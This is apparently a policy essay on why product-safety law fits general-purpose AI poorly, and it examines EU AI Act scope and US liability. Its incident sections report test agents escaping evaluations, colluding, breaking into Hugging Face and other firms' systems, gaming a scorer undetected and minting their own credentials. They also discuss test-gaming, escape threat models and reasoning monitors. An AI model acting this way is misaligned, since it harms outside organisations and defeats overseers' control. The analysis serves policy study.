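# The limits of product-safety regulation for general-purpose AI

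## Product-safety rules and the stages of a general-purpose model

Product-safety regulation sets safety conditions for a product and applies when someone sells, supplies or first uses the product. Governments have long used it for toys, machinery, medical devices and electrical goods, and have recently extended it to artificial intelligence (AI), most prominently in the European Union's AI Act. The extension suits some kinds of AI better than others. A general-purpose AI model, such as the models behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks, and other firms can build it into many different products. Its developer can also train it, test it and use it internally long before any customer sees it. Judging whether product-safety law can govern such a model requires knowing how that law handles an ordinary product and when in the model's life a sale takes place.

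### How the law treats a bicycle helmet

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for consumer goods, enforces a safety regulation for bicycle helmets. The regulation applies to helmets based on how they are marketed. According to CPSC's *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance*, headgear counts as a bicycle helmet if its maker markets it as protecting cyclists, or if a reasonable consumer could conclude from the marketing that cycling is among its uses. A helmet marketed exclusively for skateboarding is not covered. EU law calls a product's stated use its intended purpose and bases the rest of the procedure on it.

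The next step is a risk assessment for that purpose. The assessor lists the ways the product could hurt someone, including through foreseeable misuse, and rates how severe and how likely each harm is. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the usual tool, a three-by-three or five-by-five grid with severity on one side and likelihood on the other. Manufacturers then reduce the unacceptable risks in a fixed order. They first make the design itself safer, then add guards, and finally warn the user about any remaining risks. For a cyclist, an obvious hazard is a blow to the head from pavement or a curb. Padding absorbs most of the blow, and a compulsory label warns that no helmet can protect against every impact.

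Standards turn "safe enough" into something a laboratory can measure. The American rule requires at least eight samples of each helmet size. Testers keep two at room temperature, chill two, heat two and soak two, then drop them onto anvils that simulate pavement and curbs. The helmet hits the flat anvil at about 6.2 metres per second, typically after a two-metre drop. It fails if the instrument in the dummy head records a peak above 300 g (300 times the acceleration of gravity) in any sample.

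Before a product is sold, someone has to confirm that it conforms. The helmet's manufacturer or importer certifies this on a label, based on a reasonable testing programme, and keeps the test records for at least three years. An independent body checks riskier goods, such as many medical devices. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) describe a similar pattern in the EU's general rules for consumer products. A manufacturer must analyse the risks and write a technical file before the product goes on the market. The authorities presume that a product is safe if it complies with the published European standards for each of its risks. These rules also cover software, and the Commission gives chatbots as an example.

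The manufacturer's duties continue after the sale. Under the same EU rules, a manufacturer who has reason to believe that a product is dangerous must correct the problem, if necessary by recalling the product, and must inform consumers and the authorities. An injured person can also claim damages, and the prospect of paying them gives manufacturers a reason to take care. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators, treats liability as partly a response to harm and partly a way to prevent it. Applying American law to AI raises a preliminary difficulty. An article in Lawfare points out that the traditional tests for telling a product from a service, including whether it is tangible, fit AI poorly.

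Much of the work that product-safety law requires takes place at the design stage, but the event that triggers the rules comes later. In EU law, that event is usually placing on the market, which means making a product available in the Union for the first time. Free supply also counts if it is part of a commercial activity. Manufacture must be complete, and there must be an offer or agreement to transfer the product to someone else. This excludes goods in the manufacturer's stock, prototypes that a manufacturer hands over for testing and, as a rule, things that a firm makes for its own use. Some EU laws, such as the one on machinery, do cover own use, so the exemption is a drafting choice. This choice hardly matters for helmets, because an uncertified helmet that never leaves the workshop is unlikely to injure anyone.

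### From training run to product

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its life has roughly seven stages, although they overlap and developers often go back to an earlier one.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text, and often images and sound, through the model, which learns to predict the missing pieces. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, regard this "self-supervision" as the most distinctive feature of general-purpose AI. The data supply both the questions and the answers, so nobody has to choose a task other than prediction. To predict arbitrary text well, the model has to form an internal representation of the material, which it can then use for tasks it wasn't trained to do. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems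 in the AI Act*, give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which could play chess to some extent although OpenAI had not set out to teach it. It had probably learned the game from descriptions in its training data.

Further training, called post-training, makes this raw model usable. In one common method, the model produces several answers, people mark the one they prefer, and the training process rewards answers of that kind. Developers also train models on problems with checkable solutions, e.g. in mathematics and programming. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

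The developer's staff, sometimes with outside evaluators, run capability tests during or after training to measure what the model can do, for instance whether it can carry out a cyberattack unaided. If a result is worrying, the developer may train the model further.

Internal deployment means using the model only inside the organisation that developed it. Employees may have it write software, analyse data or run experiments for the next model. The model is then in full use, with access to the organisation's systems, although no customers use it.

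During limited access, the developer lets a small outside group use the model, such as testers, a government body or selected clients. Public release comes next. The developer may offer the model through an app or a paid connection to its servers, or may release it as an open-weight model by publishing the trained parameters, which lets anyone with the hardware run or change it.

Finally, other firms build on the model. Wang and colleagues distinguish adapters, who modify a model for a particular field, from integrators, who put it inside an application. The result may be a recruitment tool or a tutor for schoolchildren, and the original developer may never have heard of it.

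The first sale usually happens in the limited-access stage, but this depends on who gets access. A client who pays for early access has bought something. A business that receives the model free of charge as part of a commercial relationship has arguably also received a supply in the EU sense. An outside tester who receives an unfinished model to look for faults is more like a laboratory that receives a prototype. Pretraining, further training, most testing and internal deployment all come before the first sale. Internal deployment is use without sale, so a law covers it only if the law applies to a developer's own use, as the EU AI Act does for certain systems. Developers start adding safeguards before the first sale. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes them as combining safeguards in training, at deployment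 and in later monitoring, so that a single failure does less damage.

### Why generality strains the method

Product-safety law relies on a product's intended use because the same product can require different tests for different uses. Boine and Rolnick illustrate this with geotextiles, permeable synthetic fabrics that engineers use to reinforce or drain ground. The use the manufacturer names determines which European standard the fabric must meet, and the standard for roads differs from the one for dams.

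Task-specific AI fits this scheme well. Such a system predicts one kind of outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Its developer can test it on past cases held back from training and count how often it predicts the known outcome. Wang and colleagues argue that evaluations of this kind have an obvious target, cover a bounded set of inputs and can be reproduced by other evaluators. Over the past decade, policymakers built audits, impact assessments and similar tools on these properties. A common rule also made sense because the harms were similar across fields. Whether a system ranked job applicants or prospective tenants, the concern was unfair or unexplained decisions.

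With a general-purpose model, all three properties weaken. The model is trained to predict the next word, but hardly anyone wants it for that, so there is no obvious target to test. Evaluators instead test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with question sets that bear little resemblance to the work people later give the model. They also cannot bound the inputs, and results shift with the instructions and extra training that a downstream firm adds. One model may write children's stories, draft contracts, screen tenants and correct code, and each use raises different harms under different bodies of law. Boine and Rolnick mention researchers who used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, which a developer assessing the risks of a general writing assistant would probably not have anticipated.

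Standards are also harder to write for AI. Engineers can check each component of conventional software and then check the combination. Pouget and Zuhdi compare most machine-learning systems to the human body, which nobody designed part by part and which has to be examined by testing. When their article appeared in March 2024, AI had nothing comparable to the 300 g limit. The European Commission's research centre had assessed eight promising AI standards and rated the maturity and detail of every one as middling or poor.

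Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Under an American liability doctrine, the supplier of a component is liable for an injury only if the component was defective, if its integration made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in the integration. The doctrine depends on courts being able to tell the component from the finished product. Wang and colleagues doubt that they can once another firm has retrained the model and built an application around it.

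These problems have led to opposite recommendations for legislatures. Wang and colleagues would regulate a model's technical properties only as a last resort. They prefer a rule on use, which applies to what people use an AI system for, or to the harm that this use causes, whoever built the system. Unlike a general-purpose model, each use has a specific purpose, which a hospital or a bank can assess. Others call for a rule on development, which applies while a developer is training a model, testing it or using it internally, before any release, because the model's capabilities originate at that stage.

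### What rules on use are said to miss

The case for rules on development contains two complaints that are easily confused. One concerns capability, meaning what a model can do, whether or not its developer intends anyone to do it. Korzekwa (2023) made an early version of this complaint in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*. He described a common type of proposal in which a developer builds a system, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. Such proposals assume that the harm from a safety failure comes mainly after release. Korzekwa objected that nobody could yet reliably infer from tests how a finished system would behave in the world, and that a sufficiently capable system could do damage during development, for example by escaping its test environment. He said he was not an expert on product-safety law, and he thought that rules of this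 type might still form part of a wider regime. Leicht makes the legal point more directly in *AI Is Not A Product*, arguing that product regulation does not cover a model that its developer loses control of during internal deployment.

The other complaint concerns the direction of research, meaning which capabilities developers pursue next and how quickly. A company with a fixed stock of chips could use them to develop a cheaper version of its current model, a model for drug discovery, or automated AI research, in which AI models do the research and engineering that produces later models. A safety rule for AI in recruitment is the same whichever the company chooses. The rule may still affect the choice indirectly, since a developer has less reason to build what it cannot sell. But automated AI research is valuable to the company even if nobody outside buys it.

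Drafters need to distinguish capability from direction because a provision can address one without affecting the other. A duty to test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks concerns capability, and it does not require the company to change its research plans. A prohibition on a particular line of research concerns direction, and it could apply before there is any model to test.

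### The central argument in steps

The argument that rules on use are not enough for general-purpose AI runs as follows.

1. Product-safety rules apply when someone sells, supplies or first uses a product, and other rules on use apply to particular uses or to the harm they cause.
2. Training and testing come before these events. Internal deployment often escapes the rules as well, because there is no customer and the work is not of a kind that they regulate.
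3. A model's capabilities come largely from its training, and the purpose that its developer states does not limit them.
4. Some capabilities can lead to serious harm before release, through theft of the model, misuse by insiders or loss of control. Others can speed up the building of still more capable models.
5. Limits on what developers may sell affect what they choose to build, but too weakly to prevent dangerous capabilities or to steer research.
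6. Rules on use alone therefore leave open which capabilities developers build, how fast and in what direction.
7. Rules on development can narrow this gap at an acceptable cost, so a law on general-purpose AI should include some.

A law that covers a developer's own use would answer part of step 2 but would still not cover training. Someone could also accept everything up to step 6 and reject step 7 because the remedy would do more harm than the gap. LawAI warns that the earlier a rule applies in the chain from chips to users, the blunter it becomes, because a regulator at that point cannot distinguish good uses from bad ones. Wang and colleagues accordingly reserve their last resort for cases where rules on use are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

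## Listing what happens before a model is sold

In 2023 Korzekwa predicted that an AI model could do serious harm before anyone sold it. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI broke into another company's servers. A drafter still needs to know which stages before sale are dangerous and how good the evidence is for each. It also helps to know which safeguards are running at each stage, which outside systems the model can reach, and who would notice a failure.

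### What a test of the finished model can miss

Korzekwa distrusted tests at the end of development partly because a system can pass for the wrong reason. He cited a simulated robot hand that people trained by rating its attempts to grasp an object. It learned to place itself between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping. In another case, a researcher simulating evolution measured each mutant in a separate test environment so that he could remove any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise that environment and stopped reproducing there.

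Korzekwa also expected that a system that could plan and knew something about the wider world might find a way out of the laboratory's computers or persuade an employee to help. Escaping does not take much intelligence. He pointed to the Morris worm of 1988, a simple program that infected about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet within a day. Verifying a system before release gives little protection against one that gets out on its own.

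This was weak evidence in 2023. The simulations involved small programs, and they prove that a test can mislead but don't show how often tests of a language model do. The argument about escape rested mainly on an analogy with malware. Korzekwa offered some guiding principles but no alternative scheme.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, began in an internal test at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company started training several research models in May and June without intending to release them, and one later drove most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, played a smaller part. The test used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards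 than its customers get because it wanted to know the most that the models could do.

In the second week of July, agents (copies of the models working on their own) left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as access credentials. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets, apparently connected with the test.

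No human had directed the agents to attack anyone, and their aim was trivial. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, summarises an analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents already had the test answers, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get those answers past the automatic scorer without the cheating being detected. A risk assessment based on the exercise's intended purpose, measuring a skill, would hardly have listed Hugging Face among those at risk.

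OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised message channel and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team repaired the affected system and the tests resumed, but the leaders in charge of the repair did not realise that the agents had been communicating or what that implied.

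Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company a day later as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its systems, and on 20 July it traced the attack to its own models. It announced this the next day.

The missing safeguards made a large difference. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that giving the model the instructions and surrounding software it has in ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also has a system that monitors the models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Product-safety law requires a test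 of the version that customers get, which would have revealed little about the hazard inside the company.

In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the main model as a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated. Neither a law that applies on sale nor a duty to test models before release would ever have applied to it.

The attack itself is unusually well documented. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its own systems, and METR and Redwood worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to cover only 7 to 13 July. Outsiders depend mostly on OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June and of why nobody acted on them.

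### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

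The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environments. As at OpenAI, the safeguards used in public releases were off, although the models had been through their usual safety training.

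| Model | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name; reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the systems were real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran; used credentials taken from a security company | Considered the possibility, then reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
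| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Korzekwa had worried about systems that recognise a test and behave well until it ends. In these cases, models instead mistook the real world for a test. The newest model behaved best, which Anthropic sees as consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, though it warns that three uncontrolled cases are too few to be sure.

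The dates matter more to a drafter than the order of the models. The earliest of these incidents took place in April, and Anthropic found them in late July, after a competitor's bad news prompted it to look. It then tried to inform the organisations. The two it reached had not noticed anything, and neither had Irregular. At a failure rate of one in 23,500, which would be respectable for many products, a developer that runs well over a hundred thousand tests will still see several failures, and each may harm someone who has no dealings with the company.

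Contractors belong on the list too. Meta has also disclosed that one of its models hacked another company during a test, and it attributed the mistake to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* A law that places duties only on developers would not cover Irregular, which built the test environments in both cases. Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) notes that Google later made a similar disclosure.

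It is uncertain how common such failures are. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That does not mean 80 successful attacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out, and OpenAI had made only 27 of the cases public by then. The state also alleges that on 20 September an agent left its environment during a training run, a stage before testing, and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, according to the state, but the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. No court has ruled on these allegations.

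### Models that developers or governments hold back

Some models are finished or nearly finished but do not go on sale. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of the models it planned to release next, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It also delayed a model called Astra. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Journal reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

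In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two new systems, Claude Mythos and Fable 5, according to The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI*. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Lawfare, this forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. Alan Rozenshtein, a legal scholar and Lawfare editor, regards export control as an improvised off switch for frontier models, with serious due process problems.

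A defender of product-safety regulation can fairly count GPT-6.1 Astra as a success for the method, because OpenAI tested the model, it failed, and the public did not get it. But that result depended on OpenAI's own standards and its willingness to apply them. A decision not to release a model also restricts only its use outside the company. Axios reports that on 19 July, in a separate test, an internal model from the same family as Astra found key material left over from the earlier break-in and used it to create a new administrator credential for itself. This was more than two months before the news that OpenAI had shelved the release. A drafter should therefore ask who inside the company still runs a withheld model, for what purpose and under what monitoring. It may be that nobody does, as with the deactivated research prototype.

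### Models that help to build their successors

Automated AI research is the pre-sale activity most relevant to how fast capabilities grow, and the companies have begun to publish figures on it.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. OpenAI used a different measure in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), which covered research tasks that staff had handed to agents and that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI estimated that the agents completed 46 per cent of these tasks unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training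 runs but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code for serving models to users.

Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to an October article in Decrypt. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported at the end of November. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless much changed in a few weeks or he meant something looser than a measurable speed-up.

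These figures show that automated AI research is under way on a substantial scale and that it grew quickly at two companies during 2026. They do not show how much faster AI is improving as a result, because even if agents did half the work instantly, a project might still have to wait for the other half, or for chips to run experiments. Anthropic's figure is a share of work and OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that somebody chose to delegate, so 46 per cent does not mean that OpenAI is further along. A legislature that wanted to track the trend would first have to define a measure for all developers to use.

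### Were these ordinary security failures?

Someone could accept this account of the break-ins and still conclude that they call for no new kind of law. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He, too, thought of the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from a laboratory.

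Much of the record supports this view. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert, and the company had not switched on a monitor it already had. Anthropic regards its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. California goes further and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI ran its tests. Existing legal theories would already cover a chemical company that stored a known poison in a leaking tank.

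The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act might also apply. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites a provision that covers intentional access that recklessly causes damage. A company that deliberately disables a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to a network might fall under it, and another provision lets victims sue. But no court has decided whose intention counts when a program breaks in without instructions.

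Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, says in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats the same act by an AI agent very differently. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington thinks a criminal case is unlikely to succeed, because the company would have had to be at least reckless. The FBI also seems unlikely to pursue a developer who was merely careless. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models with the intention of committing a crime, the Los Angeles Times reports.

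Negligence fits better. A victim would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and Calo expects foreseeability to be easier to prove now that such break-ins have happened. Some scholars would make developers strictly liable, so that a victim need not prove carelessness. But a negligence claim requires a victim who knows about the injury and chooses to sue. Hugging Face knows about its injury but has said that it does not plan to sue. The organisations that Anthropic contacted learned from Anthropic itself that it had injured them. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that by late September somebody had sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks, while Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question. Congress could also narrow such claims. Treasury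 Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI laboratories were asking for an exemption from liability, which he opposed.

The objection is right about much of the evidence. The incidents make a strong case for sealed test environments, monitoring during tests as well as after release, and staff with clear authority to stop a run. Courts could eventually impose these measures through negligence law, and a statute could require them sooner. The incidents are weaker evidence for limiting which capabilities developers build, since OpenAI's analysis suggests that monitoring the company already had would have caught the problem early. A supporter of such limits can reply that precautions that are enough for today's models may not contain the next ones, but this is another prediction.

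Automated AI research is different because a model improving its successor on the developer's own computers doesn't break into any system or harm anyone a court could identify. Neither hacking law nor negligence law gives anyone a claim, however much the work changes what the next model can do.

### What the state attorneys general could do, and when

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, have gone furthest in applying existing law to what developers do before sale. Their earlier inquiries concerned products already in use. In June, for example, a coalition that included New York and Colorado demanded documents from OpenAI about user data, the safety of minors and advertising. After the Hugging Face attack, they began inquiring into developers' testing.

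On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) signed first, they asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including records of earlier intrusions, safety procedures for evaluations and any concerns raised about safeguards. They warned that OpenAI could face penalties in later litigation if it failed to preserve this material. They also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop prompting its models to attempt advanced attacks in internal evaluations until it could show that it did so in a controlled way. They cited as legal grounds state and federal laws that OpenAI "may have violated", including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes.

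Any drafter will face the problem raised by the request to stop the tests. Developers run these tests to learn how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs before release. Stopping them would remove the immediate hazard but leave the company knowing less about the model it was about to sell. The attorneys general allowed for this by making the halt conditional, but they set no standard for what counts as controlled.

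A letter cannot compel anyone, so Alabama turned to a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced on 24 August. Gizmodo (2026) lists the subpoena's demands, which include details of every employee involved in training the model, the names of those who had raised concerns beforehand, and the safety measures that OpenAI used in training. OpenAI had until 14 September to comply. The state could ask these questions about development without any statute on AI development.

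California sued OpenAI on 16 November, becoming the first state to sue over the cyberattacks, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Its main claims are that OpenAI broke state consumer-protection law by misleading consumers about how safely it tested its models, and that the tests were a public nuisance because they endangered the public and disrupted local organisations. Public nuisance is an old doctrine against conduct that interferes with rights the public shares. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to carry out its testing and development safely, which would come close to a rule on development, although for one company only. OpenAI said in a statement to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

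The money at stake may be modest. California asks for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted misled customers instead. Getting the facts has also been slow. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

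The first letter went out three weeks after the agents downloaded Hugging Face's repositories. California sued four months after the attack, and the escape it alleges for 20 September happened between the two, while several states were already investigating. A court order could still prevent later incidents, but to get one, California must first prove that OpenAI's tests have been a nuisance or that its statements about them misled people. Neither claim would much help a state that wanted to slow or redirect automated AI research before it had caused any disruption, especially against a company that had made no promises about that research.

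## Finding where a law begins to apply

On 2 August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents, because the models were being tested at the time. Disputes like this usually depend on a few provisions near the front of a statute, and five questions help to find them.

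### Five questions for any AI law

1. What does the law cover? It may be an AI system, a model or a company. The model is the trained network itself. A system combines one or more models with the software, tools and permissions that make them usable, so ChatGPT is a system and the GPT models behind it are models.
2. What triggers it? The trigger may be a sale, a first use, the start of a training run or the size of the developer's research budget.
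3. Does the intended purpose matter? If it does, a developer can partly choose its own duties through what it writes in the instructions for use.
4. What is exempt? Common exemptions concern research, testing, military use and open-weight models.
5. Once something has triggered the duties, do they reach back into development? A law that applies on sale may still require the seller to have assessed the risks during training.

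Readers can badly misjudge a law if they look only at what triggers it. The American helmet rule applies to products on the market and also covers the testing programme before sale, but only for manufacturers who intend to sell. A duty on AI developers that extends back from a sale in the same way binds a company that plans to release its model, but not one that keeps its model to itself.

Exemptions need equal care. A definition wide enough to cover every model achieves little if the research exemption takes in everything a laboratory does.

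### Two sets of rules in one Act

The AI Act began in 2021 as a product-safety proposal that sorted AI systems by their uses. ChatGPT appeared while the EU institutions were still negotiating, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, considers this adaptation the Act's achievement, but he expected that only enforcement would show whether it was enough. The older part, usually called the high-risk tier, and the newer chapter answer the five questions differently.

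| Question | High-risk tier | Chapter on general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | AI systems | Models |
| What triggers it? | Placing on the market or putting into service, including for the provider's own use | Placing on the market |
| Does intended purpose matter? | Yes: the system must be for a listed use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or be a safety component of a regulated product | No: the model's generality decides, with extra duties for the most capable models |
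| What is exempt? | Systems solely for scientific research; research, testing and development before market or service | The same, plus models in use for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market |
| Do duties reach back? | Yes, to design, data and documentation | Yes, to the main pre-training run |

In the high-risk tier, a system's intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A general writing assistant is therefore outside the tier unless its provider offers it for a listed use. If another firm turns it into a tool for screening job applicants, that firm takes on the provider's duties. AI research is not a listed use, so a system that designs and trains its own successor is not high-risk under this tier, however capable it is.

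The tier's main rules do not apply yet either. Amendments adopted this year postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For now, the Act's requirements for frontier developers are mainly in the other chapter.

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models requires every provider to write technical documentation, inform the firms that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-weight models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a compute threshold, must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The risks include cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological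 weapons, and AI acting outside human control. These duties don't depend on what the developer says the model is for, so the chapter avoids the weakness of rules based on intended purpose. However, they still apply only when a model is placed on the market, which is the usual trigger in product-safety law.

The duties cover work done long before a model is sold. *Generally Speaking* (2025), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the Commission counts a model's life cycle from the large pre-training run and includes all later development. Companies that use the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance assess systemic risks throughout that period. A developer that expects to sell in Europe therefore has to prepare during training. It may also have to notify the Commission before training ends, because the notification period starts once it is known that the model will pass the compute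 threshold.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Reuters that the Act covers the entire life cycle of these models, according to Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell'UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*. That is a fair description for a model that eventually goes on sale, but it leaves open how the Act treats a model that is never sold.

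### The wording that sets the boundary

Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to providers, wherever they are based, who place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market or who put AI systems into service in the Union. The article does not mention putting models into service. The Act also applies to deployers (organisations that use an AI system under their own authority) if they are in the Union, and to foreign providers and deployers when their system's output is used there.

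Two later paragraphs narrow the law's scope. Article 2(6) exempts a system or model built and put into use only for science, however long people use it. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity, but only until the system or model goes on the market or into service.

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by its generality and its ability to do many distinct tasks. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, however capable they are.

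Recital 97 complicates the question of when the law begins to apply. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law that help courts interpret it but do not create rules. Recital 97 says that if a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. It also says that the duties for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Much depends on how these two passages are read together.

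### Does the Act cover a model that only staff use?

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the fullest analysis of whether the Act covers internal deployment. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls the question open but argues that the Act covers most internal deployment, and he offers four readings of Article 2(1) in support.

1. Own use. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its staff in Europe an internal coding agent has arguably done this, and the internal use is then the system's intended purpose.
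2. The market. Placing on the market requires only commercial supply, not a sale. EU guidance on product rules speaks of a business-related context, and another EU regulation treats use in the trader's own business as commercial. Internal use might therefore qualify.
3. Staff in Europe. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority. The Act sets no condition about where the system came from or whether outsiders can use it, so a developer with staff in the Union could be a deployer of its own system.
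4. Output in Europe. A developer might run an automated research system in California and send the results to colleagues in the Union. Their use of the results could bring the system within the Act.

The own-use reading is the most natural because the Act explicitly mentions own use. The market reading is much weaker. Pistillo himself doubts that it fits the ordinary meaning of the phrase, and it would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

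However, few duties follow just from a system being covered by the Act. An internal coding agent is not high-risk, so the rules for systems require little of its developer beyond avoiding the practices that the Act prohibits. The duties that might have mattered in July, such as assessing whether a model could act outside human control, are in the chapter on models and apply only if the model is on the market.

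Pistillo uses Recital 97 to get around this. Developers tend to use their most capable models internally, and those are usually general-purpose. To do useful work, such a model needs tools and permissions, which make it part of a system. He mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent that runs on the company's Gemini models and has improved its data centres, its chip design and the training of those same models. Once staff start using a system of this kind, the developer has put it into service, and Recital 97 treats the model inside it as placed on the market. The law then leaves out only models that nobody has built into a working system, which cannot do much.

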